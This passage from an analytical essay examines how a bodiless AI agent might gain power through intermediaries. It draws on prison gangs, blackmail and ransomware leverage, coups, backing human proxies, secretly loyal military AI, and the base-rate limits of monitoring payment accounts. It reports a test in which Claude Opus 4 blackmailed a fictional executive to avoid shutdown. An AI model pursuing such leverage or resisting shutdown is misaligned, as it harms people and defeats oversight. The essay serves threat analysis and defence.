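where I is what it is worth to him to be on good terms with the gang inside jail, and O is what it is worth outside. Each includes both the help he would get and the punishment he would avoid.

Suppose I is $50,000, as before, and O is $5,000. At a 30% chance of jail, the dealer will pay up to $18,500. If a crackdown raises his chance of jail to 50%, he will pay up to $27,500. For a gang that is stronger on the street than in jail, the same crackdown would lower the tax. Lessing suggests using this difference to define a prison gang.

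Harsher prisons can have the same effect as more arrests. Lessing assumes that the gang relieves a certain share of a prisoner's suffering, so its protection is worth more when conditions are worse or sentences are longer. If it relieved a fixed amount, harsher conditions would not change the tax in this simple case. Former gang members and prison directors told Lessing that protection matters more in bad prisons, which supports his assumption.

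The police could avoid strengthening the gang by concentrating on dealers who obey it, because paying the gang would then raise a dealer's risk of arrest. But they seldom know who pays. Shorter sentences would also help, since a dealer facing a month in jail needs less protection than one facing ten years. In the model, a crackdown can both reduce crime and strengthen the gang, so a falling crime rate doesn't show that the gang is getting weaker.

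Lessing compares three places where prison gangs gained power on the street with one where they apparently didn't:

| Place | Growth in prison population | Prisoners per bed | Sign of power outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 6.5-fold, 1980–2002 | 1.96 | Street gangs attended mass meetings in 1993 to hear the Mexican Mafia's rules |
| São Paulo | 8.1-fold, 1990–2012 | 1.87 | A prison gang brought the city to a standstill in 2006 |
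| El Salvador | 5-fold, 1992–2012 | 3.25 | Jailed leaders forced a three-day transport strike in 2010 |
| Nicaragua | 2.6-fold, 1992–2012 | 1.28 | None known |

Four places are too few to show that crackdowns made the gangs grow, and Lessing makes no strong claim about cause. Nicaragua, for instance, also differed in receiving fewer gang members deported from the United States. Lessing chose places where the gangs were plainly powerful because a weak gang is hard to tell from a well-hidden one. In São Paulo, for example, officials had declared the city's main prison gang "failed and dismantled" only a few years before it shut the city down. The account of how the threat works is convincing because police, dealers and gang members all describe it similarly, but nobody knows how much of the gangs' growth came from the crackdowns.

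### The PCC's paperwork

The gang that shut down São Paulo was the Primeiro Comando da Capital (PCC, "First Command of the Capital"). Prisoners founded it in 1993, a year after military police killed 111 people while putting down a prison riot. By 2018 it had about 29,000 members. In May 2006 it organised riots in more than 90 prisons and attacks on police, buses and banks outside. The attacks stopped after four days, once officials had met its leader, known as Marcola.

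*Legitimacy in Criminal Governance* (Lessing and Denyer Willis, 2019) examines hundreds of the PCC's own documents. Police seized them in 2012 from the gang's bookkeeper and its disciplinarian for most of São Paulo state outside the capital, and a state official gave copies to Denyer Willis.

The PCC supplied these dealers on credit. Over about five months, it gave some 500 dealers in 89 towns and cities 550 kg of crack and 90 kg of powder cocaine, to be paid for after they sold the drugs. At the prices in the ledgers, that was about $2.7 million of credit, although the article gives a total of $3.2 million. The PCC bought crack at 6,500 reais a kilo and charged dealers 8,500, so it would break even if 23.5% of the debt went unpaid. Lessing and Denyer Willis estimate that 14 to 27% went unpaid, so the business probably made money, but not by a wide margin.

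Although the gang lent drugs to hundreds of scattered criminals, only one of the 203 punishments in the documents was violent, an execution. A member who was late repaying a drug debt was suspended for 15 days the first time and 90 days the second, and was expelled the third time.

These penalties worked partly because the PCC kept good records. Each person's file listed earlier punishments, and gang officials could look them up from other prisons and even other states. Newly arrived prisoners usually reported their own punishments, since a lie would probably come out and count against them. The PCC also held trials for serious offences, sometimes with jailed leaders listening by phone. Other criminals could therefore assume someone the PCC had expelled deserved it, and avoid doing business with him.

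Members also had benefits to lose. The PCC spent about 85,000 reais ($45,500) a month on vans and buses that took prisoners' families to visit them, more than four times what it spent on phones and couriers. It also bought $500 worth of Easter eggs for children, and its leaders approved a plan to lend money and guns to members who had just left prison.

Lessing and Denyer Willis argue that members obey largely because they regard the rules as fair. Other researchers put more weight on fear. The documents give them some support, since 27 of the 63 people expelled over bad debts had fled their home towns, which seems an extreme reaction to losing a membership. The PCC can be mild because everyone knows what it could do. It killed many rivals before it became so orderly, and it controls more than 135 prisons in São Paulo state, where a debtor may well end up.

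An AI system could easily keep records like these, but it would have more trouble providing the things that make them matter: a steady supply of drugs, a bus to the prison and protection inside.

### What the threat depends on

Both gangs can threaten people outside prison because their targets can't avoid being locked up with people who work for the gang. The gangs rely on the state for much of this. Police bring the dealer to the jail, guards keep him there, and officials often house prisoners by gang to prevent fights, which puts newcomers under the control of whichever gang runs the wing.

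The Mexican Mafia has power only where these conditions hold. American prison gangs divide along racial lines and can generally govern only street gangs of their own ethnic group. A black dealer in Los Angeles has little reason to pay the Mexican Mafia for safety in jail, because he would look to a different group for protection. A shopkeeper who never expects to be arrested has even less reason to pay, since his p is close to zero.

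If an AI system sent a dealer the same demand, h would be zero, because nobody in the jail works for it. It could claim that someone does, and some people might believe it, but a dealer could test the claim by not paying. It could also pay a gang to carry out its threats, but the gang would then hold the power and might prefer to collect the tax for itself. Control of police or soldiers would solve the problem, if the system could get it.

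Otherwise, an agent that can only send text has to threaten a harm it can inflict with a message. The two obvious options are revealing a secret and cutting off something the target needs.

### Secrets

An agent without a body can publish a secret itself, so blackmail is the threat that suits it best. In tests that Anthropic published in June 2025, AI models controlled a fictional company's email and learned that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut them down. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other options. The executive was also fictional, so the tests don't show whether a real one would have given in.

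A blackmailer has a problem that a prison gang mostly doesn't. The gang depends on regular income, so it has good reason to leave paying dealers alone. Someone who pays for a secret can't tell whether the blackmailer has kept a copy. The rule then becomes

t < (p − q) × h

where p is the chance of exposure if the victim refuses and q is the chance of exposure even after paying. Suppose exposure would cost the victim $50,000, and the chance of it is 60% if he refuses and 40% if he pays. He should pay no more than $10,000.

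A Finnish case shows what happens when q is very high. In October 2020 a hacker emailed patients of Vastaamo, a psychotherapy company, and demanded €200 in bitcoin from each to keep their therapy notes private. But he had already put the records online, apparently by mistake. When a Finnish court convicted him in 2024, it counted 20,745 attempted extortions and 20 completed ones. Some victims may have paid without telling the police, but sending thousands of threats seems to have earned him very little.

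A victim can also reveal the secret first. In 2009 a television producer demanded $2 million from the talk-show host David Letterman to keep quiet about his affairs with staff. Letterman went to the authorities. They had his lawyer give the producer a fake cheque, and arrested the producer after he deposited it. Letterman then told his audience about the affairs. Even with a damaging secret and a rich victim, the producer still needed somewhere to deposit the money.

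Blackmail is more promising when the agent wants a single act instead of money, because an official who signs one permit to protect his marriage leaves no payment to trace. But the agent loses its hold over him if it publishes the secret, and until then it has a frightened delegate who would be glad to see it caught. It would also need a different secret for each person, whereas the Mexican Mafia can use one jail to threaten every dealer who expects to spend time there.

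### Accounts and services that people need

Locking someone out of an account can be a better threat than exposing a secret, because the agent can restore access when the victim complies and take it away again. Ransomware gangs already encrypt companies' files and then sell the companies the key.

In February 2024 one of these gangs attacked Change Healthcare, which processes payments for much of the American health system. Many pharmacies and hospitals stopped receiving payments, and the company's owner paid a ransom of $22 million in bitcoin. A second group then demanded more money over the same stolen data. This is the same problem the blackmailer had, since a company that pays may get its computers working again but can't get the stolen data back.

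Victims have also become better at refusing to pay. Coveware, a firm that negotiates with ransomware gangs, found that 85% of its clients paid in early 2019 but only 25% did in the last months of 2024. Companies that keep good backups can restore their own files, so refusing harms them less.

An AI system that already ran a company's payroll, stock and customer accounts might not need to break in, because the company could find it very hard to manage without the system for a week. The PCC's dealers were similarly dependent, since a dealer who defaulted would have to find another supplier. This kind of dependence can grow without any threat, and the company might give way on small matters to avoid trouble.

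How much power the system would get from this depends on who can switch it off and how quickly the company could replace it. Many people depended on GPT-4o, but OpenAI could still withdraw it. A company that has dismissed everybody who understood its accounts is much more exposed than one that can restore yesterday's backup, rent a different model and lose only a day's work. Even then, an open threat would probably work only once or twice, because the company would immediately start looking for a replacement.

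Dependence therefore looks like the most plausible substitute for force, especially if the agent never has to mention it. It gives the agent less power than a jail gives a prison gang, because people who depend on a service are usually free to prepare for losing it.

### Italy's 41-bis

States have tried to break the power of jailed leaders by cutting their communications. Italy has gone furthest in western Europe. Article 41-bis of its prison law, introduced in 1986, originally covered prison emergencies. In 1992, the year Mafia bombs killed the magistrates Giovanni Falcone and Paolo Borsellino, parliament extended it to Mafia prisoners.

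About 730 people were under the 41-bis regime in early 2023, according to The Local's *'41-bis'*. They live in single cells, go outdoors for limited periods in small groups, and get one short family visit a month through a glass wall. They can't receive books or newspapers from outside. CrimeTalk's *Anti-Mafia in Italy* adds that guards record the visits, and that prisoners who have no visitors get a ten-minute phone call each month instead.

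The state's declared aim is to stop bosses from running their organisations from prison. The Local reports a second aim of persuading them to give evidence, since cooperating is the way out of the regime. Both aims can conflict with prisoners' rights. Recording visits may be necessary to stop orders getting out, but offering relief only to those who cooperate puts pressure on the right to silence.

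Mauro Palma, then Italy's national guarantor for the rights of prisoners, examined the regime over two years, visiting 11 prisons and interviewing 748 people. Marini's *Report Decries Use of Solitary Confinement in Italian Prisons* summarises his findings. Officials often renewed the restrictions automatically, without checking whether a prisoner was still dangerous. They held 51 leading figures in "reserved areas", which were even more isolated than the rest. At Cuneo they put extra bars on the windows to stop prisoners communicating, which also cut off light and air.

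Marini also writes that "experience shows" prisoners still communicate every day with one another and with criminals outside. The article gives no cases or figures for this, and it isn't clear that the claim comes from Palma. The bars at Cuneo are firmer evidence, but they show only that officials worried about messages passing between cells. In 2013 Salvatore Riina, the former head of Cosa Nostra, was held under 41-bis but could still talk to another prisoner in the yard, where investigators secretly recorded him threatening a prosecutor.

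The 41-bis regime probably makes it much harder for a boss to give regular orders, but it is less clear whether it weakens the organisation he leaves behind. Riina was held under 41-bis after his arrest in 1993, and within a few years Provenzano was running Cosa Nostra from hiding.

The harm to prisoners is easier to establish than the benefit. The Council of Europe's anti-torture committee criticised the restrictions in 2019 for endangering rehabilitation. The European Court of Human Rights and Italy's Constitutional Court have both upheld the regime but called for changes, including an end to the censorship of letters between prisoners and their lawyers and to the ban on cooking in cells, which did little to stop anyone sending orders. Palma later called for a radical revision and complained that the regime too often has no end, according to Terzogiornale.

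### Isolation elsewhere

Brazilian officials first tried to isolate the PCC's leaders from their followers by moving them to other prisons, but the leaders recruited new followers there. Lessing and Denyer Willis think these transfers helped the gang dominate São Paulo's prisons and spread across the country. The 2006 attacks began just after the state moved hundreds of prisoners, including leaders, to a remote high-security prison. In 2019 the authorities transferred Marcola and 21 others to federal prisons with much tighter controls, but there seem to be no good measurements of the effect.

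The PCC may be unusually hard to weaken in this way. After 2002 Marcola replaced the founders' personal rule with posts that members hold in turn, so the gang can fill a post when its holder is cut off.

Smuggled mobile phones are a more ordinary reason why isolation fails. Prison directors and wardens have told Skarbek that the phones are an "unstoppable force" that undermines their efforts to suppress gangs. A hunger strike in California suggests that leaders can reach other prisoners even from very strict isolation. In July 2013 prisoners in the isolation unit at Pelican Bay, several of whom officials considered leaders of rival gangs, called the strike to protest against long-term solitary confinement. Supporters outside publicised the call, so it was partly an open campaign, and about 30,000 prisoners across the state joined at first.

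El Salvador has tried both relaxing isolation and making it almost total. In March 2012 the country's two main gangs agreed to a truce, and the government moved their leaders from isolation to less strict prisons and let them have phones. The national murder rate fell by 60%. Lessing takes this drop as proof that the leaders could control their members on the street. The drop doesn't show that isolation had been causing murders, since the better conditions were part of a bargain, and killings rose again in 2014 as the truce fell apart.

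Since March 2022 the government has done the opposite, arresting more than 80,000 people, many on thin evidence, and cutting most of them off from visits, calls and letters. By official figures, murders fell from more than 100 per 100,000 people in 2015 to fewer than two in 2024, and by most accounts the gangs have lost control of the streets. Human rights groups have documented torture and hundreds of deaths in custody.

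Lessing would expect an indiscriminate crackdown to strengthen a prison gang, but only while the gang can still reward and punish people inside prison. The government seems to have taken that ability away. It also jailed so many members that few were left outside to collect money. Because it did all this at once, nobody can say how much the isolation contributed.

A company that runs an AI system on its own computers could isolate it more completely than Italy isolates a Mafia boss, since the system has no visitors and can't shout to people outside. But a copy on someone else's computers could keep sending threats, much as Provenzano carried on after Riina's arrest.

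## Office-holders and armed force

A prince or a general already has people who obey, money to pay them and prisons for those who refuse. An agent that can only send messages could skip most of the earlier steps if it persuaded one such person to act for it. But the office-holder would still decide how to use that power, and could stop cooperating at any time.

### Luther's prince

Martin Luther, a friar and professor at the small Saxon university of Wittenberg, began attacking the Church's sale of indulgences in 1517, and printers soon spread his pamphlets across the German lands. In May 1521 Emperor Charles V issued the Edict of Worms, which forbade anyone to shelter Luther and offered a reward for his capture. After that he could hardly travel outside Saxony, so he depended on print, letters and other people.

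Luther survived because his ruler, Frederick the Wise, chose to protect him. When Rome summoned Luther in 1518, Frederick arranged a hearing in Germany instead, and he later refused to hand Luther over. Frederick could do this partly because he was one of the seven princes who elected the emperor, and the pope wanted his help in the election of 1519. Shortly before the emperor issued the Edict of Worms, Frederick's men staged a kidnapping and hid Luther in Wartburg Castle for ten months. Jan Hus, a Bohemian priest who had made similar complaints a century earlier, had only a king's promise of safe conduct. The Church council he went to address condemned him, and he died at the stake.

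Luther usually reached Frederick through Georg Spalatin, the prince's secretary and adviser. About 44% of the letters Luther sent up to 1522 went to Spalatin, according to Becker, Hsiao and colleagues (2020) in *Multiplex Network Ties and the Spatial Diffusion of Radical Innovations*. Frederick preferred to deal with Luther through Spalatin because he didn't want to look like a rebel's friend.

Spalatin also decided for himself what was safe to publish. In late 1521 he held back three manuscripts that Luther had sent from the Wartburg for printing. Luther found out only when he visited Wittenberg in disguise that December.

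Luther couldn't even control his home town by writing to it. While he was in the castle, colleagues in Wittenberg changed the church service faster than he wanted, and crowds smashed religious images. He wrote a pamphlet against disorder, but the town calmed down only after he went back in March 1522, against Frederick's wishes, and preached eight sermons in eight days.

### The city councils

Frederick couldn't change how people worshipped in cities he didn't rule. In many of those cities, the town council had to abolish the Catholic mass and decide who could preach.

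Becker and colleagues compare two neighbouring cities on Lake Constance, about 400 miles from Wittenberg. Konstanz exchanged two letters with Luther before 1523 and sent five students to Wittenberg after 1517. One of them, Thomas Blarer, studied with Luther, came home in 1523, joined a circle of reformers and won a seat on the council in 1525. Two years later Konstanz adopted the Reformation and drove out its bishop. Überlingen, eight miles away, exchanged no letters with Luther and sent no students to Wittenberg. It burned his books, arrested visiting Lutheran preachers and stayed Catholic.

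To test whether this pattern held more widely, Becker and colleagues collected data on 300 cities of the Holy Roman Empire, leaving out Wittenberg and Erfurt, where Luther had lived. They recorded which cities received his letters, hosted him or sent students to Wittenberg before 1523, when the first cities formally became Protestant. Then they checked which cities were Protestant by 1530.

| Tie to Luther by the end of 1522 | Protestant by 1530, with the tie | Without it | Difference after adjustment |
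|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 46% | 17% | 13.6 points |
| Visit | 50% | 16% | 18.6 points |
| Students at Wittenberg | 38% | 7% | 9.7 points |
| Any of these | 36% | 6% | 12.4 points |

The last column adjusts for each city's size, printing presses, university, bishop, distance from Wittenberg and several other features. Most of the raw differences shrink by more than half after this adjustment, so much of the pattern reflects the kind of city Luther had ties to. Some of the remaining difference may also reflect this, since a city already inclined to reform was more likely to send its sons to study with him.

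The estimate for visits is higher than the one for letters, but the margins of error are too wide to rank them. When the researchers also controlled for each city's place in the trade network, using 263 cities, the estimate for having received any letter fell to 11.7 points and was no longer statistically significant. The estimates for visits, students and the number of letters remained significant.

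Becker and colleagues also simulated how the Reformation might have spread among 328 cities, 68 of which had adopted it by 1530. The simulation started with Wittenberg and six cities near it. If a city converted only when at least two of its trading neighbours had, the Reformation never got beyond those seven. If it spread only through Luther's personal ties, about 56% of the cities those ties reached would have had to convert, well above the actual 36%. Becker and colleagues conclude that Luther's contacts started the Reformation in scattered places and trade then carried it to nearby cities. Oldenburg, for instance, had no tie to Luther, but a Wittenberg-trained theologian arrived from Bremen, its main trading partner, in 1528, and the council soon abolished the mass.

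An AI system could write far more letters than Luther did, but it would still need people like his students, who went home and preached, and Blarer, who could vote on the council. Even with such people, Luther failed in almost two-thirds of the cities where he had a tie.

### The astrologer on the telephone

Joan Quigley, a San Francisco astrologer, influenced Ronald Reagan's schedule for about seven years, mostly by telephone. Nancy Reagan, who already knew her, began consulting her regularly after a gunman shot the president in March 1981. Quigley said her charts had shown the day was dangerous.

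The astrologer Joan Quigley told Nancy Reagan which days and hours were good or bad. Nancy Reagan passed this on to Michael Deaver, the deputy chief of staff, who arranged the president's events around it. After Deaver left in 1985, Donald Regan, the new chief of staff, took over this job. He kept a calendar on his desk with good days in green, bad days in red and uncertain ones in yellow, and his staff moved flights and speeches to fit it.

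Regan revealed the arrangement in his 1988 memoir, *For the Record*, which said that the astrologer had cleared virtually every major move the Reagans made while he was chief of staff. Nancy Reagan replied in *My Turn* (1989) that astrology had affected the schedule but never policy. Quigley claimed much more in *What Does Joan Say?* (1990), including some credit for softening the president's view of the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev.

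All three witnesses had a reason to be biased. Regan had lost his job after falling out with Nancy Reagan, she had her husband's reputation to protect, and Quigley had a book to sell. But they agree that Quigley influenced the timing of events, so that much is fairly safe to believe.

Timing was probably the easiest thing for her to influence, because few officials care whether a plane leaves at two or at three. To change a tax bill, she would have had to persuade advisers who knew the subject and would ask for reasons. Even so, timing sometimes mattered. Regan complained that early in 1987, during the scandal over secret arms sales to Iran, her warnings kept the president from appearing in public when he needed to answer questions.

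Quigley also depended entirely on Nancy Reagan, and she lost her influence once Regan's book made her role public. She had no power over Deaver or Regan, who followed her calendar to keep the president's wife happy.

An AI model could have this kind of influence without seeking it, since office-holders and their families can ask a chatbot for advice as easily as anyone else. Unlike Quigley, it could also give several officials the same advice without their realising it. If a minister and three aides each consulted the same model privately, all four might arrive at a meeting with the same opinion, and each would take the others' agreement as independent confirmation. This would give them less reason to reject the advice, though they still could.

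### Why soldiers follow a coup

Persuading one general isn't enough to seize a country if the other generals stay loyal. *Seizing Power* (2014), by the political scientist Naunihal Singh, examines how soldiers choose sides during coups, using a dataset of 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and about 300 hours of interviews with participants.

Singh argues that a coup is usually a coordination game rather than a battle that the stronger side wins or an election in which officers back the side they prefer. In a coordination game, each person's best choice depends on what the others choose. Most soldiers want to end up on the winning side and don't want the army to fight itself. So an officer may join plotters he dislikes if he expects everyone else to join, and may stay in barracks even though he likes the plotters if he doesn't expect others to join them.

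Suppose an officer values joining a successful coup at 5 and joining a failed one at −20, since he might be shot. Staying loyal is worth 0 if the coup fails and −5 if it succeeds. If p is the chance of success, he should join when

5p − 20(1 − p) > −5p

which means that p must be above two-thirds. The numbers are invented, but they show why plotters want to look certain to win. If officers put the chance at 60%, they all stay loyal and the coup fails. If something raises their estimate to 70%, they all join and it succeeds, although nobody has changed his mind about the government.

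This is why plotters try to seize the main broadcasting station. A broadcast reaches every barracks at once, and each officer knows that the others have heard it. The plotters announce that the armed forces are united behind them and the matter is settled, which may become true if enough officers believe it. Holding the station also makes the government look weak, because it hasn't been able to retake it. Singh also found that coups led by top commanders succeed most often and those from the lower ranks least often. Senior officers can shape expectations through meetings and ordinary orders, while a sergeant has to rely more on taking the station.

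Plotters with plenty of force can still fail to convince others that they will win. In August 1991 the Soviet defence minister and the head of the KGB, the security service, joined an attempt to remove Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. Their nominal leader's hands shook at a televised press conference, and the evening news showed Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, denouncing them from the top of a tank. Commanders hesitated, the KGB's Alpha unit did not storm the building where Yeltsin was, and the coup collapsed on the third day.

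Two coup attempts in Gabon illustrate how much a coup depends on support from armed units. In January 2019 a lieutenant and a few soldiers took over the state radio station before dawn and called on the country to rise up. No other unit joined them, and security forces retook the station within hours. In August 2023 a group of officers announced on television that they had taken power. They had the support of the Republican Guard, the unit that protected the president, and its commander became the country's new leader.

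An AI system could imitate a general's voice and call hundreds of officers at once, which might cause dangerous confusion for an hour or two. But officers know that anyone can fake a message, and they can ring a colleague or find out who is holding the radio station. To keep persuading them after that, the system would need a real unit to have moved. During the coup attempt in Turkey in July 2016, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan spoke to the country by video call, on a phone that a news presenter held up to the camera. The call helped to defeat the coup, but Erdoğan was the elected president, and much of the army and the police still supported him.

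### Backing several people at once

An AI system might do better by helping an ambitious person rise. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a 2026 essay, argues that the system could choose "a portfolio of human proxies", help each of them, and put more effort into those who made progress. It wouldn't need to be vastly more persuasive than people, because Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon all took over countries with human abilities.

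The essay grew out of a debate with a friend who thought there was "mostly an efficient market for power". Bargains disappear in an efficient market because other buyers spot them. Similarly, anyone who finds an easy route to power soon faces rivals who copy it and institutions that block it. The friend argued that, unlike a computer, which can't change its defences halfway through an attack, a society can notice that something strange is happening and push back.

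The essay replies that this market has failed before, when gifted politicians met a crisis. If those politicians were just lucky, an AI system could wait for similar luck, as Lenin waited years for a war to weaken the Tsar. It could also destabilize a society itself, and advanced AI may cause crises anyway by putting people out of work. Another objection is that even dictators have to bargain with the people around them. The essay answers that Stalin had enough control to get an atomic bomb built, and that AI surveillance would help a future dictator check on subordinates.

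It also argues that luck alone can't explain how dictators gained power, because they were unusually open about wanting it and pursued it ruthlessly. That is some evidence that ruthlessness helps, but we can infer little from it about how often ruthless people succeed. Suppose one adult in ten million becomes a dictator, one in a thousand is ruthless enough to try, and half of all dictators come from that group. A ruthless person is then 500 times as likely as the average adult to become a dictator, but the chance is only one in 20,000.

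With a thousand such proxies, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 5%. If the AI system's help made each of them ten times as likely to succeed, it would be about 39%. So backing many proxies could work if the system's help greatly improves each one's chances, but it is unlikely to succeed through numbers alone. These figures also assume the proxies are independent, but a security service that uncovered one would start looking for others.

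Germany tried something similar in the First World War. It sent guns to Irish rebels, supported Indian nationalists, and in 1917 let Lenin cross its territory by train to reach Russia. The British intercepted the guns and broke up the Indian plots, but Lenin took power that November and gave Germany what it most wanted from him, peace on very favourable terms. But Germany had no control over what he did next, and his government's embassy in Berlin helped to finance German revolutionaries.

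An AI system whose proxy took power would face the principal-agent problem in its most extreme form. The conservatives who helped to make Hitler chancellor in January 1933 expected to control him, but he pushed them aside within months. They had been ministers and army officers, and an AI system would have less to bargain with than they did, although a dictator who relied on it to watch his subordinates might struggle to give it up.

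The essay points to people who have rearranged their lives around a chatbot, and suggests that the heads of AI companies might be especially easy to persuade because they want to believe that their systems are good. Winning over one of them would be far more useful to an AI than winning over an ordinary politician, since the company's software writes other firms' code and talks to a vast number of people. But the campaign to save GPT-4o showed that devotion doesn't give users any control over computers, and a chief executive has to deal with engineers, a board and a government.

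One reader of the essay thought that evolution had already pushed human persuasion close to its limit, because persuading others has long helped people to have children. Another thought that persuasive AI might spread power more evenly if everyone had it. A third imagined a less dramatic version, in which a likeable AI system brings together five talented people who would never otherwise have met, and they do the planning. That seems the most realistic of these ideas, since the system would only have to help people who already wanted to act.

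### Albania's virtual minister

Albania appears to have given an AI system an office. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, an assistant on the government's e-Albania website, as a minister in charge of public procurement. He told his party that decisions on who won government contracts would pass from ministries "into the hands of Diella", according to IntelliNews' *Albania names world’s first AI-generated minister as Rama unveils fourth-term cabinet*.

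DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reports that the president's decree appointing the cabinet did not list Diella as a member and made Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister". The constitution requires ministers to be natural persons, so Diella couldn't vote in the cabinet even if the software were able to. In October 2025 DW found no evidence that Diella made any real decisions.

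According to DESIblitz, Diella is meant to help procurement officials draft contract terms, set the rules on who may bid, fix a maximum price and check documents. A human expert has to approve each recommendation.

How much that approval means depends on how carefully the experts check. An expert who signs whatever the software recommends is like the Sark directors who signed for thousands of companies. When DW reported, the government had published no details of the human supervision.

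Rama's government has kept Diella's title and expanded what the assistant can do. In October 2026 he presented a new version that carries out a service when a user asks for it, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Rama prezanton “Diellën 4.0”, cilat janë risitë*. *E-Albania lehtëson aksesin në shërbime, 19 prej tyre tashmë mund të kryhen* (Sheshi, 2026) reports that people can now complete 19 public services this way. The Albanian press still calls Diella the virtual minister. In November, Diella presented a new centralised procurement system in a video message, according to 24 Orë's *Më pak burokraci*.

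Diella was supposed to keep public contracts free of corruption, but ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reports that investigators are examining whether people at the agency that built it rigged public tenders. Shehu's *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (2026) reports that the actor Anila Bisha, whose face Diella uses, has sued the government, saying she never agreed to let it use her face and voice for the minister.

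Diella is therefore weak evidence that an AI system can hold office. If anything, the software is a front for Rama, who keeps the power. The case does show that a government will give software a minister's title for political advantage. Another government might go further and let its software's decisions take effect unless somebody objects in time.

### When machines can do the obeying

Frederick and the Soviet plotters both depended on armed men, he on his guards and they on the Alpha unit. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that rulers have always depended on other people, and that advanced AI could end that dependence. A dictator needs soldiers to fight, officials to carry out policy and workers to keep the economy going. Any of them can refuse, as Iran's army in effect did in 1979 when it declared itself neutral. If AI systems and robots did all these jobs and obeyed one person,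 that person could ignore strikes and mutinies, and later get rid of their own supporters.

Forethought, a research organisation, worries mainly about human leaders and describes three ways AI could help them seize power. A head of state might insist that military robots put his orders first, even above the law. The head of an AI company might build systems with a secret loyalty, which would pass the army's tests and later take part in a coup. Or a few people might keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan, hack and design weapons. Plotters wouldn't need to control the whole army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could stop other units from intervening.

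In Singh's terms, the machines would also change what human soldiers expect. An officer who knows that a thousand armed robots will obey the president will probably side with them if they are strong enough to decide the outcome, whatever he thinks of the president.

The argument depends on machines that can replace most soldiers and workers, which Forethought acknowledged were far beyond the AI of April 2025. AI has improved a lot since then, especially at work done on a computer, but no country's army can operate without people. Cost may not be an obstacle for long. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, which could fall below $1 with mass production.

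In July 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade announced that Russian soldiers had surrendered to its drones and ground robots, with no Ukrainian infantry present. People controlled the machines remotely and took the prisoners by sending commands. An agent without a body could also arrest someone this way if a machine on the spot carried out its orders.

An agent without a body would need far fewer intermediaries if machines did the work of hired hands, obedient lieutenants and armed force. Today these are separate problems because each involves persuading different people. An agent that controlled the machines would solve all three at once. It would have much less use for followers, and it could seize a building instead of leasing one. It could also make threats more easily, because it would no longer need people to carry them out, as a prison gang relies on its members in the jail to do.

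The people who decide to build the machines, buy them and connect them to a network would still matter, as would those who control their software. They are far fewer than the soldiers in an army, and they have to refuse earlier. A conscript can refuse on the day he is told to fire on a crowd, but by then an engineer who regrets installing a robot's software may no longer be able to change it.

Forethought wants governments to keep several people's consent necessary by buying military AI from more than one supplier and making sure that nobody directs enough of it to stage a coup. If one supplier's robots had a secret loyalty, the other suppliers' robots could then still resist. Buying from several suppliers would also hinder an AI system acting for itself, unless the suppliers had all built their products on the same model.

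A human leader who seized power with such machines might not keep it. Forethought warns that AI systems secretly pursuing their own goals might help with the coup and then remove the leader too. One reader of *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* asked what an AI system would do with power if it still needed people to run everything. Another answered that it would convince everyone it was safe, get them to build robots faster, and take over once it no longer needed people. Until then, it would have to keep people willing, for years, to mine the metals, run the power stations and repair the robots.

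## Which intermediaries can be watched

As long as an AI system needs people and companies to act for it, anyone watching them has a chance of noticing the system. But most of these intermediaries deal with huge numbers of innocent customers, so the main difficulty is usually false alarms.

### Ten accounts in a million

The base rate is how common a target is among everything examined. Suppose a payment company has a million accounts and hostile AI agents control ten of them. The company's test catches 99% of hostile accounts and wrongly flags only 1% of innocent ones. On average it flags 9.9 of the ten hostile accounts and about 10,000 innocent ones (1% of 999,990), so only about one flagged account in a thousand is hostile.

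If each alarm took an hour to investigate, the company would need five or six people working full time for a year. It could instead close every flagged account, but that would remove about 10,000 innocent customers along with the ten agents.

A second check greatly reduces false alarms if its errors are independent of the first's. Suppose the company gives every flagged account another test that is just as accurate. This clears 99% of the innocent accounts, leaving about 100 of them and nearly all the hostile ones. One person could investigate all of these in about three weeks.

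In practice, two tests often make the same mistakes. A student who has just moved abroad, gets money from relatives at odd times and shares a computer may look suspicious to both. If half of the innocent accounts that failed the first test also failed the second, about 5,000 would remain under suspicion.

| Checks | Hostile accounts flagged | Innocent accounts flagged | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
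| One | 9.9 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Two, independent | 9.8 | 100 | 1 in 11 |
| Two, sharing half their false alarms | 9.8 | 5,000 | 1 in 500 |

Different checks can also miss the same people. A bank, a crypto exchange and a company registry may all look at the same passport, and a cloud company that takes a bank card is partly relying on the bank's check. A front person with a real passport will probably pass all four, so the four checks are closer to one than to four separate ones. KnowBe4 hired a North Korean worker after a clean background check. It discovered the problem from the behaviour of the laptop it had posted to the worker, a check that worked because it didn't depend on the worker's papers.

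The company could also test fewer accounts. If it had good reason to think that all ten hostile agents were among a particular thousand accounts, the same test would flag about ten hostile accounts and ten innocent ones, so half of the alarms would be real. A victim's complaint is so valuable because it lets the investigator narrow the search in this way.

### The intermediaries compared

| Intermediary | Is it necessary? | What could replace it | Who already sees it | How well watching has worked | Cost to ordinary people |
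|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment and exchange accounts | For most routes | Someone else's account, gifts, cryptocurrency for some purchases | Banks, exchanges, card networks | Well at refusing known offenders, badly at finding hidden money | Frozen accounts, and no account for people without papers |
| Company registration | For a few routes | A willing person | Registries, banks | Badly against real people acting as fronts | Fees, paperwork, some loss of privacy |
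| Task markets | Only for errands | Job advertisements, followers | The site and its workers | Hardly anyone has tried | Delayed or refused jobs |
| Social platforms | For reaching many strangers | Email, telephone, other platforms | The platform, and people who get the messages | Platforms remove many fake accounts, but many remain | Wrongly deleted posts and accounts |
| Couriers and private followers | Almost always | Only other people | Friends and family | Well once police have a suspect, often after years | Very high, since it means watching private life |
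| Advisers to officials | Only for influence over government | Another adviser, or a chatbot | Colleagues, archives, journalists | Patchily, and usually afterwards | Low |
| The computers an AI runs on | Always | Another provider, or privately owned machines | Inference providers, cloud companies, owners | Fairly well against human misuse, less well against AI systems in tests | Companies reading private conversations |

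### Payment accounts and companies

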